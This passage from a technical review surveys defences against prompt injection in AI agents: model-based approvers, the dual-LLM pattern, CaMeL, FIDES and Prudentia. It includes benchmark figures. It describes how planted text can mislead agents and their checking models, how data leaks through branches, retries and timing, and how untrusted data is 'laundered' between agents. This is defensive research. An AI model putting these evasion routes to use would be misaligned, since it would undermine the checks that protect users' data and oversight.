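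Anthropic's own comparison of flagged real sessions also favoured auto mode at every severity level, but this evidence is weaker because users had chosen which mode to use.

### Can planted text mislead the approver too?

Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another is circular, because planted text that can mislead the agent may also mislead the model that checks it. They argue that better models do not remove this problem, because the checking model still has the same kind of weakness as the agent.

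Anthropic keeps most of the untrusted text away from the classifier, so an email that the classifier never reads can't influence its decision. This answers the simplest form of the objection well, and it resembles the reason for leaving the agent's words off an approval screen. OpenAI's reviewer is more exposed because it reads tool outputs. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. But reading tool outputs also gives the reviewer evidence that Anthropic's classifier lacks, such as the output of a search that explains where a job number came from.

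Withholding text does not fully isolate the classifier, because it still reads tool calls written by an agent that may have been misled. It also reads the project's instruction file, so that file has to come from someone the user trusts. Anthropic describes removing tool outputs only for review requests that Claude Code sends itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the main model's requests, and the description does not cover that arrangement.

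The two layers of defence may also fail together. Planted text is most likely to mislead an agent when it makes a harmful action look like part of the user's task, and such an action may look reasonable to the classifier too. If an injection misled the agent 1% of the time and the classifier missed 7% of harmful actions, independent failures would give attacks a success rate of 0.07%, but the real rate could be considerably higher.

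People can be manipulated too, so that objection alone isn't a reason to prefer human approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the model approver also did better than people, but recognising a clearly dangerous command is different from knowing what a particular user wants.

### What can only the user decide?

Wang and colleagues' case for keeping people involved rests largely on this difference. Users often give vague instructions, such as "fix this bug", which offer little guidance to a judge that uses the instruction as its standard. Sometimes the instruction makes an attack possible. A user who asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions has, in a sense, authorised whatever the file says. Anthropic's own results also suggest that a judge struggles with vague instructions, since most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging consent.

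They also argue that limits are more reliable when people state them directly than when a model infers them. Software can instantly check a rule that allows reading only within one folder, and persuasion can't change the result. A model asked whether some other file is "relevant" to a task has to guess at the user's circumstances.

They also treated the absence of automated intent checks from all 21 products as evidence that companies had learned from experience to rely on people. Within months, Anthropic had made such a check its default, which weakens that argument. The change doesn't prove that companies were wrong before or are right now, because they also have commercial reasons to interrupt users less. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated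 decisions that they can't inspect or control well.

Neither side defends asking the user to approve every command. Wang and colleagues describe current approval systems as broken, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users of auto mode can also write rules that require confirmation for chosen commands. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the remaining judgement to give to a model.

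Asking what the user meant is different from asking permission to run a command. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which clarifying questions improved agents' success on software tasks by up to 74%. They suggest an agent should look for ambiguities before it starts and ask about them while the user is still thinking about the task. Auto mode instead encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A product could combine a model approver with more questions at the start, but Wang and colleagues have not yet built or tested their proposal.

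## How does CaMeL decide when to ask the user?

If a tool call would break a policy, CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, can block it or ask the user. All other calls run without a question. CaMeL uses ordinary software to work out where each value in the call came from and who may read it, and checks this against a written rule. The model approvers in Claude Code and Codex instead judge whether an action seems acceptable. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., March 2025) introduced CaMeL.

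### The dual-model pattern

CaMeL builds on an idea that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He expected approval fatigue to defeat any assistant that asks about every action, and instead proposed dividing the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

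An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between the privileged and quarantined models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a placeholder such as $VAR1. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display $VAR2, without either text having been part of its input. Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model in one case, when the answer must come from a fixed set of categories and the controller can check that it does.

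Planted text in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't make the privileged model call another tool. Willison still called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the pattern protects the control flow (which actions run, and in what order) but not the data flow (which values go into them). Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model has chosen the right action, but the document goes to the wrong person.

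### From a request to a checked program

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and adds a way to track data. It handles a request in five steps.

1. The privileged model, or planner, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool has run.
2. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
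3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches a capability to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that this record has two parts: the value's sources and its permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the call, its arguments and their capabilities to a policy. The policy is a short function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason. For example, one policy allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.
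5. If the policy allows the call, it runs. If not, the software blocks it or asks the user.

The capabilities of fetched data depend on the tool and sometimes on the item. For example, the allowed readers of a calendar event might be the user and the people invited, and its description might count as trusted only if the user wrote it. Someone has to write these rules for every tool, as well as the policies.

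The planner has to be a capable model, but the quarantined model can be much smaller. Willison points out that the smaller model could run on the user's own computer, so that the company providing the planner never sees the user's emails.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user writes "Send Bob the budget file. His address is in Monday's meeting notes." The planner might produce this program:

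```
notes   = read_notes("Monday")
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

Bob and Carol can both edit the notes, so the software treats the notes as untrusted. The user wrote the budget file and has shared it only with Bob. As the program runs, the interpreter records the following capabilities.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
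|---|---|---|
| notes | Shared notes (untrusted) | User, Bob, Carol |
| address | Shared notes, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | User, Bob, Carol |
| budget | User's own file (trusted) | User, Bob |

The first three lines only read or extract information, so CaMeL runs them without asking the user. The policy for the last line could allow the email to go out without a question if the user supplied the recipient's address or if the recipient is already allowed to read everything in the email. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a summary of the design, describes a similar policy for calendar invitations.

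| Situation | User supplied the address? | Recipient may already read the file? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes contain Bob's address, and the user has shared the file with him | No | Yes | Runs silently |
| Notes contain Bob's address, but the user has not shared the file with him | No | No | Blocks or asks |
| User typed Bob's address in the request | Yes | Either | Runs silently |
| Notes contain an attacker's planted address | No | No | Blocks or asks |

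In the last case, the planted text changes the value of "address" but not the program. The planner wrote the program without seeing the notes, so the attacker can't add a line that sends a second email. The changed address also fails the policy, because it didn't come from the user and its owner isn't allowed to read the budget. CaMeL doesn't need to recognise the text as an attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that the same protection applies when planted text changes a file name. If the user had asked for "the document Bob wanted" and the notes named a confidential salary file, the policy would stop the email because Bob isn't allowed to read that file.

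The policy treats the second and fourth cases the same. If the software asks the user in both, the user has to check whether the address is Bob's, and a user who approves without checking could send the budget to the attacker. CaMeL therefore reduces the number of questions without making people better at answering them. The capabilities could help if the software used them to build a trusted screen showing that the address came from notes other people can edit.

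Planted text can also affect the content of an email. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send the day's schedule to their boss, whom they name. Planted text in the calendar might corrupt the message, but it can't change the recipient.

### Why more steps do not hide a leak

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a CaMeL policy judges one call at a time, which makes it sound like a per-call gate. But a per-call gate sees only a file name and a recipient, while a CaMeL policy also sees the history of the data. When the interpreter makes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, *z* inherits the sources of both, as in Hossain and colleagues' lineage monitor. CaMeL also tracks readers, and only people who may read both *x* and *y* may read *z*:

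Readers(*z*) = Readers(*x*) ∩ Readers(*y*)

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two documents, one that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text made from both. An extra step can therefore add sources or remove readers, but it can never remove sources or add readers. If a program summarises the budget, translates the summary and adds a greeting, the attacker still may not read the result.

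The same caution can block legitimate work. In the earlier example of the auditor's file, CaMeL would stop the totals as well as the raw rows, unless the developer added a rule that releases sums to people who may not see the individual amounts. Capabilities also don't replace the running totals that catch split payments.

The protection works only while the interpreter keeps the capabilities attached. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls the result a formal guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the code implements the design correctly. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's normal mode sometimes lost the untrusted label during extraction and let attacks through, while its strict mode stopped every attack tested.

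### Conditions and loops

Strict mode addresses the harder problem that untrusted text can influence a value without being copied into it. For example, if a user asks the agent to book a table for five, or for six if Anna's reply says she is coming, her reply determines the party size even if it doesn't contain the number.

```
seats = 5
if extract("Is Anna coming?", reply) == "yes":
    seats = 6
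book_table(seats)
```

Both numbers come from the user, but whoever wrote the reply decides which one the agent uses. An interpreter that tracks only how values are copied would treat the chosen number as fully trusted. In strict mode, CaMeL also tracks how the condition affects values, so it treats any value set inside the branch as untrusted, like the reply.

This is harmless in the restaurant example, since the user meant to let Anna decide. But a condition can reveal private information. If a program sends a message only when a bank balance is above some amount, the recipient learns something about the balance even if the message doesn't mention it. Loops have the same effect. If a program sends one reminder for each overdue invoice, anyone who can count the reminders knows how many invoices are overdue.

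Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL tracks conditions incompletely because it updates a value's capability only on the branch that runs. If Anna replies "no", the program skips the line that changes "seats", so the number 5 keeps its trusted status, even though her reply determined that number just as much as a "yes" would have. Researchers have known since the 1970s that tracking only the branch that runs makes it hard to account for what would have happened on the other one.

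Private data can also leak through retries, which happen outside the interpreter. If a program fails, CaMeL can ask the planner for a new one and try again. Whether the policy blocked the last attempt may depend on private data, so each failure can reveal a little, and repeated attempts can reveal much more. CaMeL censors error messages to limit the leak, but offers no formal guarantee.

These gaps are less dangerous than they would be in an ordinary agent, because the attacker doesn't write the program. Untrusted text can affect which of the planner's branches runs, but it can't add new ones. How much protection this gives depends on the program. In one of the banking tasks that Garby and colleagues ran, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner sometimes wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so the file's contents determined which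 tools ran. An attack then succeeded when the policies were off.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen need many more branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner prepare for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. An average program contained about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for tasks with ordinary tools. An attacker could imitate an expected cookie notice and lead the agent down a branch meant for the real one. CaMeL's policies can check an action such as "send this file to Bob", but they are hard to apply to a click at certain coordinates, which could do anything. Foerster and colleagues tested cross-checks instead, such as comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, but these can also fail. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that can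 look at the screen before each decision.

### How many tasks can CaMeL complete?

The 2025 evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. According to Aktagon, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and successful attacks fell to zero for most models and groups of tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an earlier figure of 67% for tasks solved.

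Researchers who ran CaMeL again in 2026 found that turning its policies on had much greater drawbacks. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks three times with each of two models. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran the messaging tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. All the results below are from runs without an attack.

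| Tasks and model | Solved with policies off | Solved with policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Messaging, four models | 13 to 17 of 21 (62% to 81%) | 4 to 6 of 21 (19% to 29%) |
| All tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | 49 of 97 (51%) |

Two other full runs with CaMeL gave similarly low results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 29 of 97 harmless tasks solved and no successful attack in 629 attempts. *Kairos* (2026) reports 40.4% of harmless tasks solved and an attack success rate of 0.4%, with the policies on.

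The original 77% is closer to the later results without policies than to those with them. It is not clear why, but the models differ, and at least some of the later researchers had to adapt the released software for their own tests. Where the same researchers tested both settings, turning the policies on caused a large drop, so separating the two models can't be the main reason for the lower scores in those tests. The choice of mode mattered much less. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, CaMeL solved nearly the same number of messaging tasks in strict and normal mode.

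Kolluri and colleagues point out that the usual comparison between CaMeL and an undefended agent is uneven. Nobody answers CaMeL's questions during these tests, so a task fails if it needs a call that the policy stops. The undefended agent runs every call, as if a user had approved them all. The 38% for banking is therefore the share of tasks that CaMeL finished with no help from a user, and it could finish some of the others if a user approved the stopped calls.

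It would not fix all of them. In the run with Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 of the 97 programs passed the checks but didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planner might fix many of these. Some tasks, such as working through a to-do list in an email the planner can't read, are also a poor fit for a program written in advance.

### What do the policies add to security?

Separating the two models already stops most of the benchmark's attacks. Garby and colleagues checked whether the program for each banking task could plausibly carry out each attack, and in 97 of the 144 combinations it couldn't. For example, a program that summarizes recent payments has no line that sends money. Across the two models, 5 attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs with the policies off, and none succeeded in 588 with them on.

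That is a small gain for halving the number of tasks solved, but the benchmark may understate it. All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 messaging attacks without policies, so those attacks couldn't show any benefit from policies.

Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a harsher test on their own system, ELBA, which also tracks where data comes from. They forced the part of the agent that reads untrusted text to obey the attacker. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies again reduced the number of tasks completed, which fell from 523 to 351 of 735 under attack with Claude Opus 4.7. The test shows how much such policies can matter once a model has been misled, though it doesn't measure CaMeL itself.

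### Adapting CaMeL for companies

Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, argue that CaMeL treats too many uses of untrusted data as equally risky. They propose three levels:

- **Green.** Reading public or widely shared data needs only a basic check of where the data came from.
- **Yellow.** Changes within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder, need a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted.
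- **Red.** Actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as emails and bank transfers, need the full policy check and approval by more than one method.

They expect the three-level version to reduce the number of questions, but whether it does depends on the agent's tasks. Its red level requires approval even for a call that satisfies the policy. In the budget example, CaMeL sends the file without asking if Bob already has permission to read it, while the three-level version would ask. A company whose agents mostly send emails could therefore get more questions than it does with CaMeL.

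Tallam and Miller's proposal also covers two problems outside CaMeL's original scope. First, CaMeL treats everything in the user's request as trusted, although a user might paste in text that an attacker wrote. Tallam and Miller would scan requests for suspicious links and phrases. Second, a summary may repeat a planted instruction, such as a request to forward a file, which the user might then follow by hand. Tallam and Miller would scan the agent's output for such instructions. Both scans look for signs of an attack, so they can miss attacks worded in ways they don't check for. They may still be useful additions, but they lack the main advantage of CaMeL's policies, which don't depend on recognising attacks.

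Tallam and Miller suggest switching to strict mode whenever the number of times a loop repeats depends on private data. The software could also limit the number of repetitions or combine many small calls into one. They also recommend hiding differences in running time, since a program that takes longer for some values can reveal which value it handled. Padding every operation to its longest possible time would slow the agent down.

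CaMeL is slower than a single model because the quarantined model may have to read many items. Tallam and Miller estimated in 2025 that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They suggest reusing programs for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary code instead of a model. In their internal tests, these measures cut both the time and the amount of text processed by up to half. They don't report a test of the whole proposal.

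Policies also need upkeep. A company with hundreds of tools may end up with hundreds of policy functions, some of which contradict each other. Tallam and Miller recommend keeping them in one place and sharing common rules, such as "share only within the company". This helps companies with staff to maintain the policies, but not private users, who have no such staff. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies makes him nervous.

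### Several agents working together

Delegation between agents causes the same problem for CaMeL as for Claude Code's auto mode, because the second agent treats the first as its user. If the first agent includes untrusted text in its instructions, the second agent's planner reads that text as a trusted request.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies set. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained planted text. The first two agents followed their original programs, but the notification agent's planner received the planted text as part of its instructions and planned an extra email to an outsider. The paper calls this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes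 trusted by crossing from one agent to another.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request that one agent sends another into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can refer to by name but can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool and passes the capabilities along with the data. The coordinating agent can therefore say "send the attached summary to the colleague" without exposing the notification agent's planner to the summary.

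Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the rate varied widely between models, from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Boundary laundering explained every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents, so the weakness is real, but it was rare on this benchmark.

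In tests on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Most failures happened because a task turned out partway through to need a step that the agent's program didn't include. Sometimes an agent returned data for the wrong machine or period, and the agent that had requested it continued without detecting the error.

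None of these tests used policies beyond the separation of instructions and data, so the results leave out the larger penalty that policies caused in the single-agent tests. Multi-CaMeL works only when agents form a hierarchy in which each takes instructions from one other agent. Agents that share a memory or send messages in both directions would need further rules to keep untrusted data from becoming instructions.

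## How many confirmations are left when only policy violations trigger one?

Few confirmations are left on benchmark tasks without an attack. Kolluri and colleagues tested agents on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo. With GPT-5, an agent that asked before every consequential action, such as a payment or an email, needed about 52 confirmations over the tasks it completed. An agent called Prudentia, which asked only when a call would break a policy and planned its work to avoid such calls, needed about seven and completed more tasks. These counts assume that the user answers every question correctly, and some of Prudentia's questions authorise much more than one action.

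Prudentia builds on FIDES, a Microsoft design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Both label data and check where it goes, as CaMeL does, but a FIDES agent chooses one step at a time and can look at results along the way.

### How labels combine

A FIDES label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and lists the people who may read it. When the agent makes something new from several pieces of data, the software combines their labels and keeps the stricter result for both trust and readers. The result is untrusted if any of the data is untrusted. As in CaMeL, only people on every reader list may read the result, so combining data for A, B and C with data for B, C and D leaves only B and C.

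The combined label is called a join, and it is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both of the labels it combines. Labels that combine this way form a lattice, which means that some labels are stricter than others and any two have a join. For example, joining (T, {A, B}) with (U, {B, C}) gives (U, {B}). The order of joins doesn't matter, so the software can keep one running label for everything the model has read.

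FIDES uses this running label because nobody can reliably trace which part of a model's input led to a particular output. It therefore treats every output as influenced by the entire input. Once the model reads one untrusted email, its context and every call it makes afterwards are tainted.

### The two policies

The first policy, trusted action, allows a consequential call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The second, permitted flow, allows a call that sends data only if every recipient has permission to read that data.

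The software checks both in the same way. A call has a label ℓ for the decision to make it and a label ℓᵢ for each argument. The policy sets the strictest label allowed for each, written π for the decision and πᵢ for the arguments. The call complies if ℓ ⊑ π and every ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ, where ⊑ means "is no stricter than".

Permitted flow alone doesn't stop a prompt injection. Planted text could still make the agent send Bob a misleading message if Bob is allowed to read everything in it. The policy only limits what a misled agent can reveal. Trusted action prevents planted text from triggering the call, but it would also stop many legitimate calls.

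Kolluri and colleagues apply the trusted action policy to most consequential tools. A tool that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two policies. If a user asks the agent to send a private file to an outsider, and the agent has read nothing untrusted, it sends the file without asking for confirmation because the software treats the disclosure as intended.

### How FIDES avoids tainting the context

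Suppose a user asks an agent to send their three latest emails to a colleague as a chat message. An ordinary agent reads the emails, which taints its context, so sending the message violates the trusted action policy. FIDES uses the dual-model pattern to keep the context trusted, so the model passes the emails to the messaging tool as variables, without reading them. Unlike the original pattern, FIDES hides only data that would make the context's label stricter, so the model can still see trusted details.

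If the user wants a summary instead, the quarantined model can write it into another variable. Costa and colleagues call both tasks data-independent, because the right sequence of calls is the same whatever the emails contain.

A task such as "add a meeting to my calendar if one of these emails requests it" is data-dependent, because the agent has to learn something from the emails before it can choose its next call. It could ask the quarantined model for a yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a single such answer is unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy could allow the agent to act on it. They left this option out of their AgentDojo tests. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run couldn't tell whether such an exception was harmless or had let through a leak.

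The agent can instead open the variable and read the text. This taints the context, so any later consequential call needs the user's approval.

In tests with GPT-4o, 152 genuine attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. Hiding data in variables therefore stopped most attacks, but the agent could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. No attacks succeeded when the policy checks were on.

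### How to count the questions

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. Let *v*ᵢ be the number of calls in task *i* that break a policy, and so need a person's answer. The first measure, the human-in-the-loop load, adds these up over the tasks the agent completes:

Load = Σ *v*ᵢ, over completed tasks

The second is the task completion rate with at most *k* interventions per task, out of *n* tasks:

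TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes four, asking 0, 0, 1 and 10 questions, and fails the fifth. Its load is 11. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60%, and TCR@∞, which allows any number of questions, is 80%.

The load leaves out questions from failed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues exclude them because failing agents mostly repeated the same blocked actions, which a user would soon notice and stop. But a real user would answer some of those questions before giving up, so the load understates the user's work. An agent can also lower its load by failing the tasks that need the most questions.

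The usual comparison with an undefended agent is as uneven for FIDES as for CaMeL, because it sets the undefended agent's TCR@∞ against FIDES's TCR@0. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, those figures are 62.5% and 50.1%, a gap of 12.4 percentage points. Under the same conditions, FIDES completes more tasks than the undefended agent. When someone answers its confirmation requests, FIDES completes 64.3%, compared with the undefended agent's 62.5%. FIDES completes 50.1% without asking anything, whereas an undefended agent that had to ask before each consequential action and got no answer would complete only 24.3%.

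This correction is fair for people who would otherwise approve each action themselves, but it is less relevant to someone who runs an agent with every check turned off. That person already gets the 62.5% without any confirmation requests, at the risk of an attack. They would lose the 12.4 points if they switched to FIDES and refused to answer its requests. People who let a model approve actions also see far fewer requests than users of the agent in this comparison.

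### Ten approvals or one endorsement

Prudentia keeps FIDES's enforcement and changes how the agent plans. It tells the model the label of its context and the policy for each tool. Before the model opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. The model can then ask the user to endorse the data, and the endorsement changes the data's label from untrusted to trusted.

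Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an email that contains a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, its context becomes tainted and the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can complete all ten items without asking again.

Endorsement reduces the number of questions only if at least two consequential calls follow. With one call the number stays the same, and with none endorsement adds an unnecessary question. The model has to predict how many such calls will follow before it reads the text. In one test, a user asked for a summary of a day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The model predicted that it would only report information, so it opened the variables without endorsement and finished without asking the user to confirm anything.

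Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for private data, such as a single approval that lets the agent share a document with anyone. Kolluri and colleagues decided that whether sharing is appropriate depends too much on who would receive the data and why, so the user approves those calls one by one.

### What a mistaken endorsement allows

If the user gives one wrong answer about the to-do list, all ten actions are allowed. Whether this is worse than asking ten times depends on what the attacker has planted and on how well people judge text compared with actions.

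Suppose a user recognises a bad email and a bad call equally well, 90% of the time, and each answer is independent. If one of the ten items is planted, it gets through 10% of the time under either method. If all ten are planted, separate approvals let at least one through 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but almost never all ten. A single endorsement lets all ten through 10% of the time and none otherwise. Both methods let one harmful action through on average. Endorsement makes harm rarer but more severe, so it is worse if it would take ten bad payments to ruin the user, and better if a single leaked password would be enough.

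People may not judge approval and endorsement requests equally well. An approval request can show a concrete effect, such as a $500 payment to a stranger. For an endorsement request, the user sees a text and has to work out what the agent might do after reading it. The text may be long, and the planted part may be hidden. But someone who answers one question instead of ten has less reason to develop approval fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues did not test either kind of question on people. They suggest showing labels and the origin of the data, but leave the screen design to future work.

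Planted text in an endorsed email could also trigger an action outside the list of ten items, because an endorsed email leaves the context trusted. That action could even send private data to an outsider, since a sending tool needs to satisfy only one of the two policies and a trusted context is enough.

Requiring both policies for every sending tool would close this gap, but the agent would ask for confirmation whenever a user deliberately shared something with a new person. Garby and colleagues' programming language for agents, LLMbda, makes each endorsement an explicit command that a reviewer can find in the program. They proved that endorsing data as trustworthy leaves the protection of secrets intact. This guarantee helps only if the sending policy still checks the readers when the context is trusted.

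*APPA*, a later design (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), ties each approval to one exact call and leaves all labels unchanged, so a mistaken approval authorises only that call. Alone, this would bring back the ten questions, but a fixed rule or a second model may answer them instead of the user.

### Results on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents. The first asks for confirmation before every consequential call, and the second differs only in using labels to decide when to ask. The other two are FIDES and Prudentia. The figures are averages over repeated runs without attacks.

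| Model | Measure | Asks every time | Basic labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Questions on completed tasks | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| | Completed with no questions | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| | Completed with any number | 72.2% | 72.2% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini | Questions on completed tasks | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| | Completed with no questions | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
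| | Completed with any number | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | Questions on completed tasks | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| | Completed with no questions | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| | Completed with any number | 70.1% | 70.1% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | Questions on completed tasks | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
| | Completed with no questions | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| | Completed with any number | 72.3% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

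Basic labels cut questions by a factor of up to 1.5 without changing which tasks the agent completes. In the paper's main results, Prudentia asks up to 1.9 times fewer questions than FIDES (with o4-mini) and completes up to nine percentage points more tasks without asking (with o3-mini). The gains are much larger with GPT-5, where Prudentia asks 5.7 times fewer questions and completes almost 16 points more tasks without asking. It also completes 79.5% of the tasks with at most one question each, which is nearly all the tasks it can complete with GPT-5.

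With GPT-4o, by contrast, Prudentia asks three times as many questions as FIDES and completes fewer tasks without help. Kolluri and colleagues find that models trained to reason before they answer handle variables and labels better, and GPT-4o was not trained this way. FIDES's count of 7.8 questions with GPT-4o is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent completed only 56.3% of the tasks. All four models are now old, and the pattern suggests that newer ones would gain more from this kind of planning.

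The planning makes the agent more expensive to run. On the banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost per task rose from 0.4 cents with basic labels to 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost. A few cents is a small price for avoiding an interruption, but the longer instructions and extra planning steps also slow the agent down.

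### Why no questions were needed on WASP

WASP tests agents that use a web browser on copies of GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, while text planted on the page is meant to divert the agent. Kolluri and colleagues ran the 84 test cases with GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini.

Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases, depending on the model, but never diverted Prudentia. The ordinary agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, since almost every click or keystroke counts as consequential, while Prudentia needed none. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks, partly because the planted text that interfered with the other agent never reached it.

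The result depends on the choice of tasks. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so Prudentia could leave every post in a variable. Kolluri and colleagues say that FIDES does about as well on these tasks, so the result comes from hiding the text, not from Prudentia's planning. A request such as "upvote the most helpful answer" would force the agent to use the posts' content.

### What if the user answers wrongly?

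Neither benchmark tests the user's judgement. The AgentDojo runs contained no attacks, so approving was always correct and the researchers only counted the confirmations. The WASP runs contained attacks but triggered no confirmations. People make many mistakes when they face a harmful request, and in Prudentia, mistakenly approving one overrides the policy.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a different arrangement, in which the software blocks every policy violation and nobody can override the policy. The reviewer sees only calls that the policy permits, mainly those the agent makes after reading untrusted text. With a fully compromised model and no review, 23.1% of runs still had some unauthorised effect, such as a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. Adding review reduced this to 8.7% and required 0.57 questions per harmless task.

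Asking the user to confirm only the most severe actions led to 0.31 questions per task and prevented no attacks, because the policy had already blocked every severe action an attacker tried. Questions helped only with actions the policy did not cover.

The simulated reviewer reduced harm, though mistakes made the reduction smaller. On a scale from 0 to 10, average harm was 0.69 with the policy alone, 0.11 with a reviewer who never tired, and 0.39 with one who tired quickly, based on assumed error rates. However, this arrangement blocks legitimate actions outside the policy, even if the user wants them.

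### Why longer tasks bring the questions back

Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests partly because its tasks are short. An agent typically reads something, acts on it and finishes, so a tainted context has few later actions to block. In a longer task, labels can only become stricter as the agent reads more. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a label is too strict for a call, further reading cannot fix it. Someone has to approve the call or relax the label, or the software has to clean the data.

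Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this build-up label creep. They simulated groups of agents, without any language model, and counted the tool calls that ended up under a strict label. Fewer calls did when agents communicated directly or when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. In one set of runs, the share of calls under a strict label was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central agent than in an ideal layout. Even the ideal layout couldn't prevent label creep, so the number of confirmations depends heavily on safe ways to relax labels.

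APPA reduces the build-up by reading untrusted text in a temporary copy of the conversation. The copy can return only an answer in a fixed form, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the software then discards the copy. The main conversation stays trusted if the developer has decided in advance to trust answers of that form. That decision amounts to an endorsement, which the developer makes once for a type of answer without seeing any particular text. An attacker can still make the copy return a false severity level.

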